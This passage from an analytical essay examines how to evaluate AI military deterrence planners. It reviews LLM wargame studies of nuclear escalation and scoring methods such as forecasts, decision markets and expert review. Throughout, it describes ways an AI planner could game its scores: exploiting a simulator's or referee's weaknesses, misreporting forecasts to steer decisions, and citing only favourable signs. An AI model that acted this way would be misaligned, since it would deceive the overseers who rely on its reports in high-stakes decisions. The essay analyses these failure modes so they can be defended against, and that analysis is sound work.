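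The rules of the game may have contributed too. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. A player that noticed this had good reason not to back down. No player in the 21 games chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even the symbolic one. Payne suggests that the models' training might explain this, or that they treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation, but the territory rule would also discourage concessions.

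The effects of a simulation's rules are easily mistaken for the models' behaviour. In another benchmark, *Age of LLM* (2026), pairs of language models play a strategy game in which each sees only part of the map. The paper withdraws an earlier description of its results as a "failure of deterrence", because the pattern came mainly from a rule that kept missile launches secret.

Payne also reports that high mutual credibility accelerated conflict. The evidence is three games in which a model played itself:

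| Players | Credibility on each side | First nuclear-level move | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Gemini against Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

The Claude game fits the claim that credibility speeds up conflict, but the GPT-5.2 game had high credibility on both sides and never went beyond nuclear signalling. The game with low credibility reached the nuclear level soonest. The Claude and GPT-5.2 games, in which each model played itself, also used different scenarios. The three games show that credibility doesn't guarantee restraint, but they are too few to establish that it speeds up conflict.

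The finding about deadlines matters more for ranking planners. Claude won all three of its open-ended games against GPT-5.2 and lost all three with a deadline. GPT-5.2 typically went no further than deploying tactical nuclear weapons in the open-ended games, but under a deadline it typically went as far as threatening the other side's cities. Payne warns that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not be the whole cause. Still, an evaluator who ran only open-ended games would have ranked Claude above GPT-5.2, while one who ran only games with deadlines would have ranked GPT-5.2 higher.

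Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions, and newer versions have since replaced all three models. Semafor's *AI chatbots show hawkish tendencies in war simulations* (2026) adds that the results can't be extrapolated to the real world, because the scenarios were extreme and governments in them often faced a first strike or annihilation.

### A benchmark without an opponent

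In a much larger study, models give advice instead of playing a game. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), published in August, contains 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers put different countries in the decision-maker's role and added sentences that raised the stakes, which produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered every prompt five times. They included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and several Chinese models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7.

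In the escalation scenarios, the model recommends one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. No answer counts as correct. The main score is the share of answers that recommend threatening or using nuclear force, with every scenario weighted equally. It ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and every model recommended using nuclear force less than 2% of the time.

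This test measures a model's tendency to escalate, not its ability to deter. Each scenario ends with the model's recommendation and no adversary responds, so a threat that would have prevented a war gets the same score as one that would have started one. A planner could get a low escalation score by giving advice that would keep the peace or by advising a government to give in to every demand.

The benchmark is more useful as a warning about simulated adversaries. On average, the models chose a nuclear option in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, in otherwise identical scenarios. Jensen and colleagues point out that some of this difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. But a model's five answers to the same escalation prompt all agreed only 43% of the time, and for 24% of prompts they included both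 nuclear and non-nuclear options. If one of these models played the adversary, a single pair of runs, one with the threat and one without, would often differ even if the threat had no effect.

### Do language models decide as people do?

The most thorough comparison with experts is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), in which 214 people with backgrounds in areas such as the military, intelligence and government played a two-move game about a US–China crisis near Taiwan. They worked in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams. The game had 21 possible actions. GPT-3.5 showed no statistically significant difference from the experts in how often it chose 16 of them, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the more advanced models matched the experts on fewer actions.

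For paired runs, a model's reactions to changes in the situation should match people's, and this matters more than whether it chooses each action as often as they do. The results were better on this measure. The researchers randomly assigned each team to be told that China was trying either to escalate or to preserve the status quo, and this affected the choices of the experts and all three models.

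However, the models could not represent different kinds of leader. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their decisions. This is a serious defect in a simulated adversary, because a threat that stops a cautious government may fail against a determined one. Fearon's explanation of why credible threats fail in crises depends on this difference.

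Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, compared six newer models, including ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with students at American universities who had played four simulations, about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire. The models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time in the first round, but only 16% to 33% in the second, which the wildfire simulation did not have. Each decision offered three to six options, so random choices would match the students' between 17% and 33% of the time. The models therefore did little or no better than chance in the second round. Deterrence depends heavily on later rounds, when the adversary decides how to respond to the threat.

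Two groups of students might also disagree with each other, so low agreement doesn't prove that the models were unrealistic. High agreement wouldn't prove that they were realistic either, because the people in these studies were playing a game with no real country at stake. Cohen (2026) argues in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* that even a model that matched how people decide in a wargame would not capture how strange real people are.

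### What the designer decides

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, War on the Rocks, 2026) describes a game in which language models led Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed countries with a long-standing border dispute. In the first two rounds, the models set their own goals and found ways to avoid escalation, even after League and Dawson gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

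That instruction strongly influenced the baseline risk. A designer would include it if they thought the real adversary was determined to take the territory, and omit it if they thought the adversary was bluffing. Paired runs would then measure the threat's effect on the adversary the designer imagined. The result would depend on the designer's assumptions, just as the number of deterred attackers in ARMOR's model depends on the payoffs that experts supply.

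Past records may not show which designer is right. As with the garrison, while the threat is in place, a dangerous adversary that it mostly restrains can attack as often as a mild one that it doesn't affect. Paired runs would show a large effect in a simulation of the first adversary and none in a simulation of the second. Determining which simulation resembles the real adversary requires evidence other than how often it attacked while the threat was in place.

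Evaluators could instead check a simulation against historical crises, which offer more behaviour to compare. Payne sees simulation as a powerful tool for studying strategy but says it must first be calibrated against known patterns of human reasoning. But a language model was probably trained on accounts of the Cuban Missile Crisis, so if it reproduces what Kennedy did, it may be repeating those accounts.

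Payne's games open with a crisis already under way and one side assigned to be the aggressor. Because no player can decide against starting a crisis, the games can test immediate deterrence but not general deterrence.

Even for immediate deterrence, the result may be misleading if the designer puts adversaries into a crisis they would not have started. In the earlier illustration with 900 governments, the third that would back down in a crisis never challenged when resistance was likely, so the success rate in crises was zero. A simulation that drew its challengers at random from all 900 would produce a success rate of 33%. To avoid this error, the simulation would have to start in peacetime and let each government decide whether to challenge.

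### Learning the simulator's weaknesses

Developers already use simulations to improve military plans. *IFPV* (2026) describes a system that generates operational plans, tests them in simulated combat against an opponent and feeds the numerical results back. If a developer trained a deterrence planner this way, it would learn whatever worked on the simulated adversary, including tactics that would not work on a real government.

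For example, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) tests how a prompt's language affects nuclear decisions. As Jensen and colleagues summarise it, some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. A planner trained against such a model might learn that warnings in Japanese work unusually well. An overseer would probably notice this, but might miss a phrase or sequence of deployments that happened to make the model cautious.

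The referee can have weaknesses too. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), an early wargame study, used a separate language model to describe the consequences of the players' actions. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that when language models both play and referee, their words determine what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world. A planner could then succeed because its description of its deployment persuaded the referee that the adversary would back down.

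Developers could train the planner against one set of models and test it against others, which should expose tricks that work only on the models it trained against. The test would still miss weaknesses that all the models share. Solopova and colleagues found that the six models agreed with one another slightly more than with the students, and that all of them tended to justify their choices in terms of stability and cooperation, with little adversarial reasoning. A planner that did well against all six might still be unprepared for a government that reasoned differently.

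### Rejecting bad planners

A flawed simulation can still show that a planner is dangerous. Matlin argues that wargames can serve as stress tests that expose failures, but not as a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A failure can be stronger evidence than a pass. In a hypothetical test that 95% of good planners and 60% of dangerous ones pass, a failure is eight times as likely from a dangerous planner as from a good one. A pass is only 1.6 times as likely from a good planner as from a dangerous one, because most dangerous planners pass too.

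Some tests don't need a realistic adversary. Evaluators could create 100 simulated neighbours and program five of them to attack within a year if nobody threatens them. The true baseline risk is then 5%, so a planner whose estimates average 20% is exaggerating the danger. Evaluators can establish this without knowing what any real government intends. They could also program a neighbour to attack only if the planner moves troops to its border, so that the planner has provoked any attack that occurs. Because the evaluators know which adversaries the threat deterred, they can check whether a proposed score rises when the planner deters more attacks or only when it writes more alarming reports.

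A good planner can also score badly in a simulation. If the simulated adversary escalates at every opportunity, a patient planner will score badly even if it would do well against a cautious government. Evaluators should therefore give more weight to failures that recur against many different adversaries, or that would be mistakes against any of them, such as starting a crisis with a neighbour that wanted nothing. If a planner fails only when the designer has ordered the adversary to win at any cost, it may be that no threat could have stopped that adversary.

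## What could a planner be scored on in the real world instead?

A simulation tests a planner against adversaries that somebody designed, and fixes to an attack-based reward still leave the baseline risk unknown. Instead of counting attacks, evaluators could score the planner on its forecasts, the adversary's responses to small choices made by lottery, signs of what the adversary is doing or thinking, or experts' opinions of the planner's reasoning.

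### Forecasts

A planner that recommends a deployment presumably predicts that it will make an attack less likely. Evaluators can ask the planner how likely an attack is within the year and score the answer when the year ends. They need a proper scoring rule, which gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports its actual probability estimate.

A common example is the Brier score. It counts an attack as 1 and quiet as 0, then squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, so lower scores are better. If the true chance of an attack is 5%, an honest forecast scores 0.9025 when an attack comes and 0.0025 when it doesn't, which averages

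0.05 × 0.9025 + 0.95 × 0.0025 = 0.0475.

A forecast of 20% would average 0.07, and a forecast of 0.5% would average 0.0495. In general, reporting f when the true chance is q worsens the average by (f − q)².

This rewards honest forecasts, but slowly when attacks are rare. Suppose the true chance of an attack in a given year is 0.5%, and one planner forecasts 0.5% while another forecasts 5%. The accurate planner scores about 0.0025 better in each year without an attack, and a single attack wipes out about 35 years of those gains. It scores better in the long run only because attacks happen once every 200 years on average.

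A deterrence planner must also make two forecasts, say a 0.5% chance of attack with a deployment and 5% without. If the government deploys, evaluators can score only the first forecast, so a second forecast of 50% instead of 5% would have received the same score. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* makes the same point about experts who bet on the results of several options. Bets on the rejected options are void, so experts lose no money by placing misleading bets on them.

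### Steering the government's choice

The forecast for the option not taken is never scored, but it can still influence the decision. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) explains this with an example from the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm, adapted here to a crisis. Suppose a firm warning leaves a 50% chance of an attack and a withdrawal leaves a 75% chance, and the government takes whichever option has the lower forecast. If the planner reports both risks honestly, the government issues the warning and the planner's expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.25. If the planner instead claims that the warning carries an 80% risk, the government withdraws, and the planner's honest 75% forecast for withdrawal has an expected score of 0.1875. The planner improves its score because the outcome of a withdrawal is easier to predict, even though a withdrawal is more likely to end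 in an attack.

Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this if the decision maker always takes the option that looks best. A symmetric rule treats all outcomes alike, regardless of which ones the decision maker prefers. A government could abandon symmetry, let the planner choose, and reward it for good outcomes, but for deterrence that is the same as the attack penalty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) also points out that a forecaster can get the top score under such a rule with incorrect forecasts.

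In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues studied markets in which experts predict the results of each option before a decision maker picks one. In their example, a manager chooses between two developers, and the market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes the true figures are 70% and 80% can earn money only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to push the market's forecast for B below 70%. Similarly, a planner that could predict the results of naval patrols better than its rivals would have a reason to understate how well garrisons would work.

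Chen and colleagues prove that experts have a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Evaluators can then divide the usual score by the probability of the option the decision maker chose. If a government deploys with probability 99% and stays home with probability 1%, evaluators can score the forecast about staying home only one time in 100, but they multiply that score by 100. On average, both forecasts matter as much as if evaluators could always observe both outcomes.

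To get honest advice about a garrison this way, the government would have to leave the border unguarded about once a century. If the baseline risk of attack is 5%, it would see an attack in one of those unguarded years about once in 2,000 years. The weighted Brier score for that attack would be about 90, compared with about 1 for an attack in a guarded year, so that one score could outweigh the rest of the planner's record. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) warns that small probabilities bring highly variable rewards and large worst-case losses. Chen and colleagues show that the possible loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

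Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad option at random. Few allies would accept protection that depended on a lottery, and an adversary that knew about it might wait for an unguarded year. Once the government has the forecasts, it also has little reason to hold the lottery, since it would rather take the best option. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies a decision maker that chooses its own decision rule, and finds that the rule that serves it best removes the incentive for honesty.

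### Setting two planners against each other

Hudson avoids the lottery by using two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the other's. Steering the government towards a predictable option then raises both original scores equally, so neither forecaster gains by it. In theory, the government can take the option it prefers and get honest forecasts about that option. The proof assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities, and Hudson's experiments used only a toy environment.

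The forecast for the rejected option still doesn't count toward the score. If two planners trained on similar data both put the baseline risk at 20% when it is really 5%, neither loses points as long as the garrison stays. Hudson describes a stricter version in which the decision maker always chooses an option the forecasters disagree about, if there is one. That would mean withdrawing a garrison because two planners disagreed about what would happen without it.

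Evaluators could also compare the planners' recommendations. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) analyses a government whose decisions have visible results and an opposition whose proposals nobody tries. One side knows everything the other knows and more. Each cares only about winning the comparison, which is roughly what training on it would produce in a planner.

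If both planners choose at the same time, a suitable score can identify the better-informed one in the long run. If one sees the other's choice first, no such score works in general. Even in the first case, with two options, no score can both identify the better-informed planner and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and a coin toss would already achieve half. A government could find out which planner knew more, but might get poor decisions in the meantime.

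### Varying small choices on purpose

A lottery is easier to accept when all its options are acceptable. A commander may have no strong preference between two patrol routes, or between a May exercise and a September one. The planner forecasts the adversary's response to each option, a random draw picks one, and evaluators compare the responses. If both options are equally likely, each forecast has a weight of only 2.

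Suppose a neighbour's aircraft cross the border in 30% of weeks in sectors with ordinary patrols and 20% in sectors with extra patrols. By the earlier formula for comparing two planners, evaluators would need about 290 sector-weeks with each level of patrol to detect this difference. With 12 sectors, that would take just under a year, whereas comparing two reasonable planners by the number of invasions under each would take thousands of theatre-years.

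If the aircraft can easily move between sectors, each week's draw should decide whether the whole border is patrolled. If each sector is drawn separately, a flight that shifts from a patrolled sector to an unpatrolled one lowers one count and raises the other, so the patrols seem to deter flights even if the total stays the same. Drawing once a week for the whole border gives fewer independent draws, so the trial would have to run longer.

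The adversary also has to notice the change in time to respond. An attacker can't react to ARMOR's draw for a particular morning, so comparing mornings with and without dogs could show how many people the dogs caught, but little about how many the whole schedule deterred. To learn about deterrence, the police would have to change the schedule's probabilities for long enough that observers noticed, which brings back part of Taylor and colleagues' objection to switching the system on and off.

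Choosing exercise dates by lottery could reveal provocation as well as deterrence. If a neighbour puts its troops on alert within days of each exercise, whichever month the lottery picks, the exercises are probably the cause. Scorers could then mark down a planner that predicted no reaction.

Cyber operations may offer more room for such trials than troop deployments do. Healey (2024) argues that repeated interactions should make it possible to measure how well cyber deterrence moderates states' behaviour, whereas nuclear deterrence is visible only when it fails. His main framework tracks adversary activity over time and treats a decline in the frequency and severity of incidents as a sign that defensive measures might be working. Without random assignment, the decline could have other causes, such as attackers getting better at hiding. A government could get firmer evidence by introducing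 a new response policy to different industries in random order.

None of this carries over well to an alliance or a permanent garrison. Part of their effect comes from the belief that they will still be there next year, and a government that suspended an alliance at random would undermine that belief. Replying to a patrol also requires little of the adversary, so the reply is weak evidence of what the adversary would do when the stakes were high. If a planner can choose which decisions enter the lottery, it might offer only those where it expects to look good. An adversary that learned of the trial could also stay away from the patrolled sectors to make the patrols seem effective.

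### Signs between the threat and the outcome

When a deployment deters an attack, the adversary notices the deployment, expects an attack to go worse, and drops or postpones its plans. Evaluators could look for signs of these steps instead of waiting to see whether an attack occurs.

American doctrine has recommended something similar. US Strategic Command's *Deterrence Operations Joint Operating Concept* (2006), written for the period to 2025, describes deterrence as influencing how an adversary sees the benefits of acting, the costs of acting and the consequences of holding back. Under this concept, planners should decide which of these perceptions they want to change before they choose a course of action, and develop measures of effectiveness for those changes where possible. In one example, the United States tries to keep an adversary from escalating a limited war by convincing the adversary's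 leaders that it might overthrow them if they escalate but is less likely to do so if they hold back. Evidence that the leaders were becoming convinced would be more informative than another week without escalation.

A sign is useful if it is more common when the threat has worked than when no attack was coming. In the single-garrison example, the garrison prevented an attack in only 4.5% of quiet years. Suppose the adversary withdraws its field hospitals from the border in 60% of the years when the garrison prevented an attack and in 20% of the other quiet years. Seeing the hospitals leave then raises the probability that the garrison prevented an attack from 4.5% to about 12%. Three independent signs of the same strength would raise it to about 56%. But the signs are rarely independent, since one order to stand down can move hospitals, fuel and radio units together.

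Specific signs tend to be better evidence than general ones. Sweijs and Bertolini note that before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence correctly read the build-up as preparation for an attack because medical equipment and other support had arrived alongside the offensive forces. Tanks alone would have been more ambiguous. Unlike a record of quiet years, this observation also provides evidence about the baseline risk. If the medical units had withdrawn, however, evaluators would still have had to work out whether a Western threat was the reason.

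Sweijs and Bertolini also warn of the streetlight effect, named after a drunk who looks for lost keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. A scoring system is especially prone to this because it needs numbers. Satellites can count tanks every day, while reports of what leaders told each other are scarce and harder to score. A planner scored on tanks within 50 kilometres of a border might learn to recommend flights that make the adversary hide its tanks under trees.

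The adversary can also manipulate the signs. It might send field hospitals to the border to frighten a neighbour into concessions, or hold them back until the last moment to hide an attack. Intelligence about its deliberations is more direct evidence of whether it was deterred, but a source may be passing on what the adversary wants the defender to hear. Strategic Command concedes that an adversary's perceptions "cannot be fully known with high confidence", although it thinks intelligence and analysis can reveal a good deal about them.

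The planner itself can deceive evaluators by reporting selectively. Suppose it monitors 20 signs that its deployment doesn't affect, each with an independent 10% chance of improving sharply in a given month. There is an 88% chance that at least one will improve, and the planner can present that one as the effect of its deployment. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the list of signs before the deployment and having someone else collect the data. Strategic Command's planning process helps, because planners write down the effects they want before they settle on a plan.

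Signs can also make forecasts easier to score. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* describes methods in which experts forecast observable proxies for the consequences of each option, so that evaluators can score the forecasts whichever option is chosen. For example, a government considering a deployment could ask whether satellite images will show new fuel depots near the border within a month. It can check the answer before it decides, so it doesn't have to make the decision by lottery. A planner that answers many such questions well probably understands the adversary's preparations, though it may still be wrong about what would stop the adversary.

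### Expert review before the outcome

Experts can judge a plan before anyone knows how it turns out, so hindsight can't bias them and a sensible plan doesn't lose marks because an unlikely attack happened. They can check the planner's facts and reject a plan that threatens the other side without giving it any reason to hold back.

Strategic Command's guidance would make a reasonable checklist for scoring plans. A plan should state its aim in the form "Deter adversary X from taking action Y under conditions Z". It should explain how the adversary's leaders see their choices, and consider competing interpretations where the evidence allows more than one. It should also consider how the plan would affect other potential adversaries. The plan should list the main uncertainties, including who makes the decisions, what those people believe, and how unsure they are about what would follow. On the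 last point, the guidance mentions that Japan's leaders in 1941 did not know how the United States would respond to an attack.

A plan can meet all these requirements and still be wrong about the adversary. Wright (2025) notes that people forecast even their own decisions poorly and misjudge how events such as a lottery win or a serious illness will affect them. Forecasting the decisions of foreign leaders, as deterrence planning requires, should be harder. This evidence is indirect because Wright describes people in general, not specialists reviewing military plans. But specialists can also misjudge an adversary, as American agencies showed in 1961 when they disagreed widely about Soviet missile launchers.

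Airport security offers another indirect comparison. Taylor and colleagues note that experts are generally inconsistent with one another and don't produce numbers. They also describe a multi-year programme that compared seven ways of assessing airport security, in which the method that averaged experts' qualitative ratings ranked highest. This shows that people in the field trust such ratings, but not that the ratings predict attacks. Averaging reduces the effect of individual experts' quirks but doesn't remove mistakes that most of them share.

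In a more active review, experts would play the adversary and look for ways around the plan. Taylor and colleagues discuss live tests in which a "red team" probes an airport's defences. These tests are realistic but hard to repeat, and some of the guards need to know about them so that nobody gets hurt. For a military plan, a red team can use a tabletop exercise instead. NDU Press (2016) describes how the Naval War College uses wargames to examine deterrence strategies and the perceptions behind players' decisions. Players may find a response that the planner overlooked, but they can't show that the real adversary would choose it.

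If training rewards a planner for high ratings, its plans may become better, or they may only become more pleasing to the judge, like the medical answers trained on a rubric. Evaluators could mix in plans with known faults, such as a baseline risk that contradicts the attached intelligence, and count how many the experts catch. They could also ask experts to rate each plan independently before discussing it, so that a confident colleague doesn't sway the rest.

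| Basis for the score | What evaluators observe | What they still have to assume | How a planner could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | Whether an attack follows the option that the government chose | The chance of an attack under the other options | Exaggerate the danger of the rejected option, or steer the government towards a predictable one |
| Small choices by lottery | The adversary's responses to each option | That responses to small moves say something about larger ones | Enter only choices where it expects to look good |
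| Intermediate signs | Force movements and intelligence about deliberations | That the signs are genuine and that the threat caused them | Report only favourable signs, or push activity out of sight |
| Expert review | The plan's facts and reasoning | That the experts understand how the adversary would react | Write persuasively and play down weak assumptions |

Adding these four scores into one total would let a planner make up for poor forecasts with persuasive writing. If evaluators keep the scores separate, they will notice a planner that impresses experts but repeatedly misjudges the response to a patrol.
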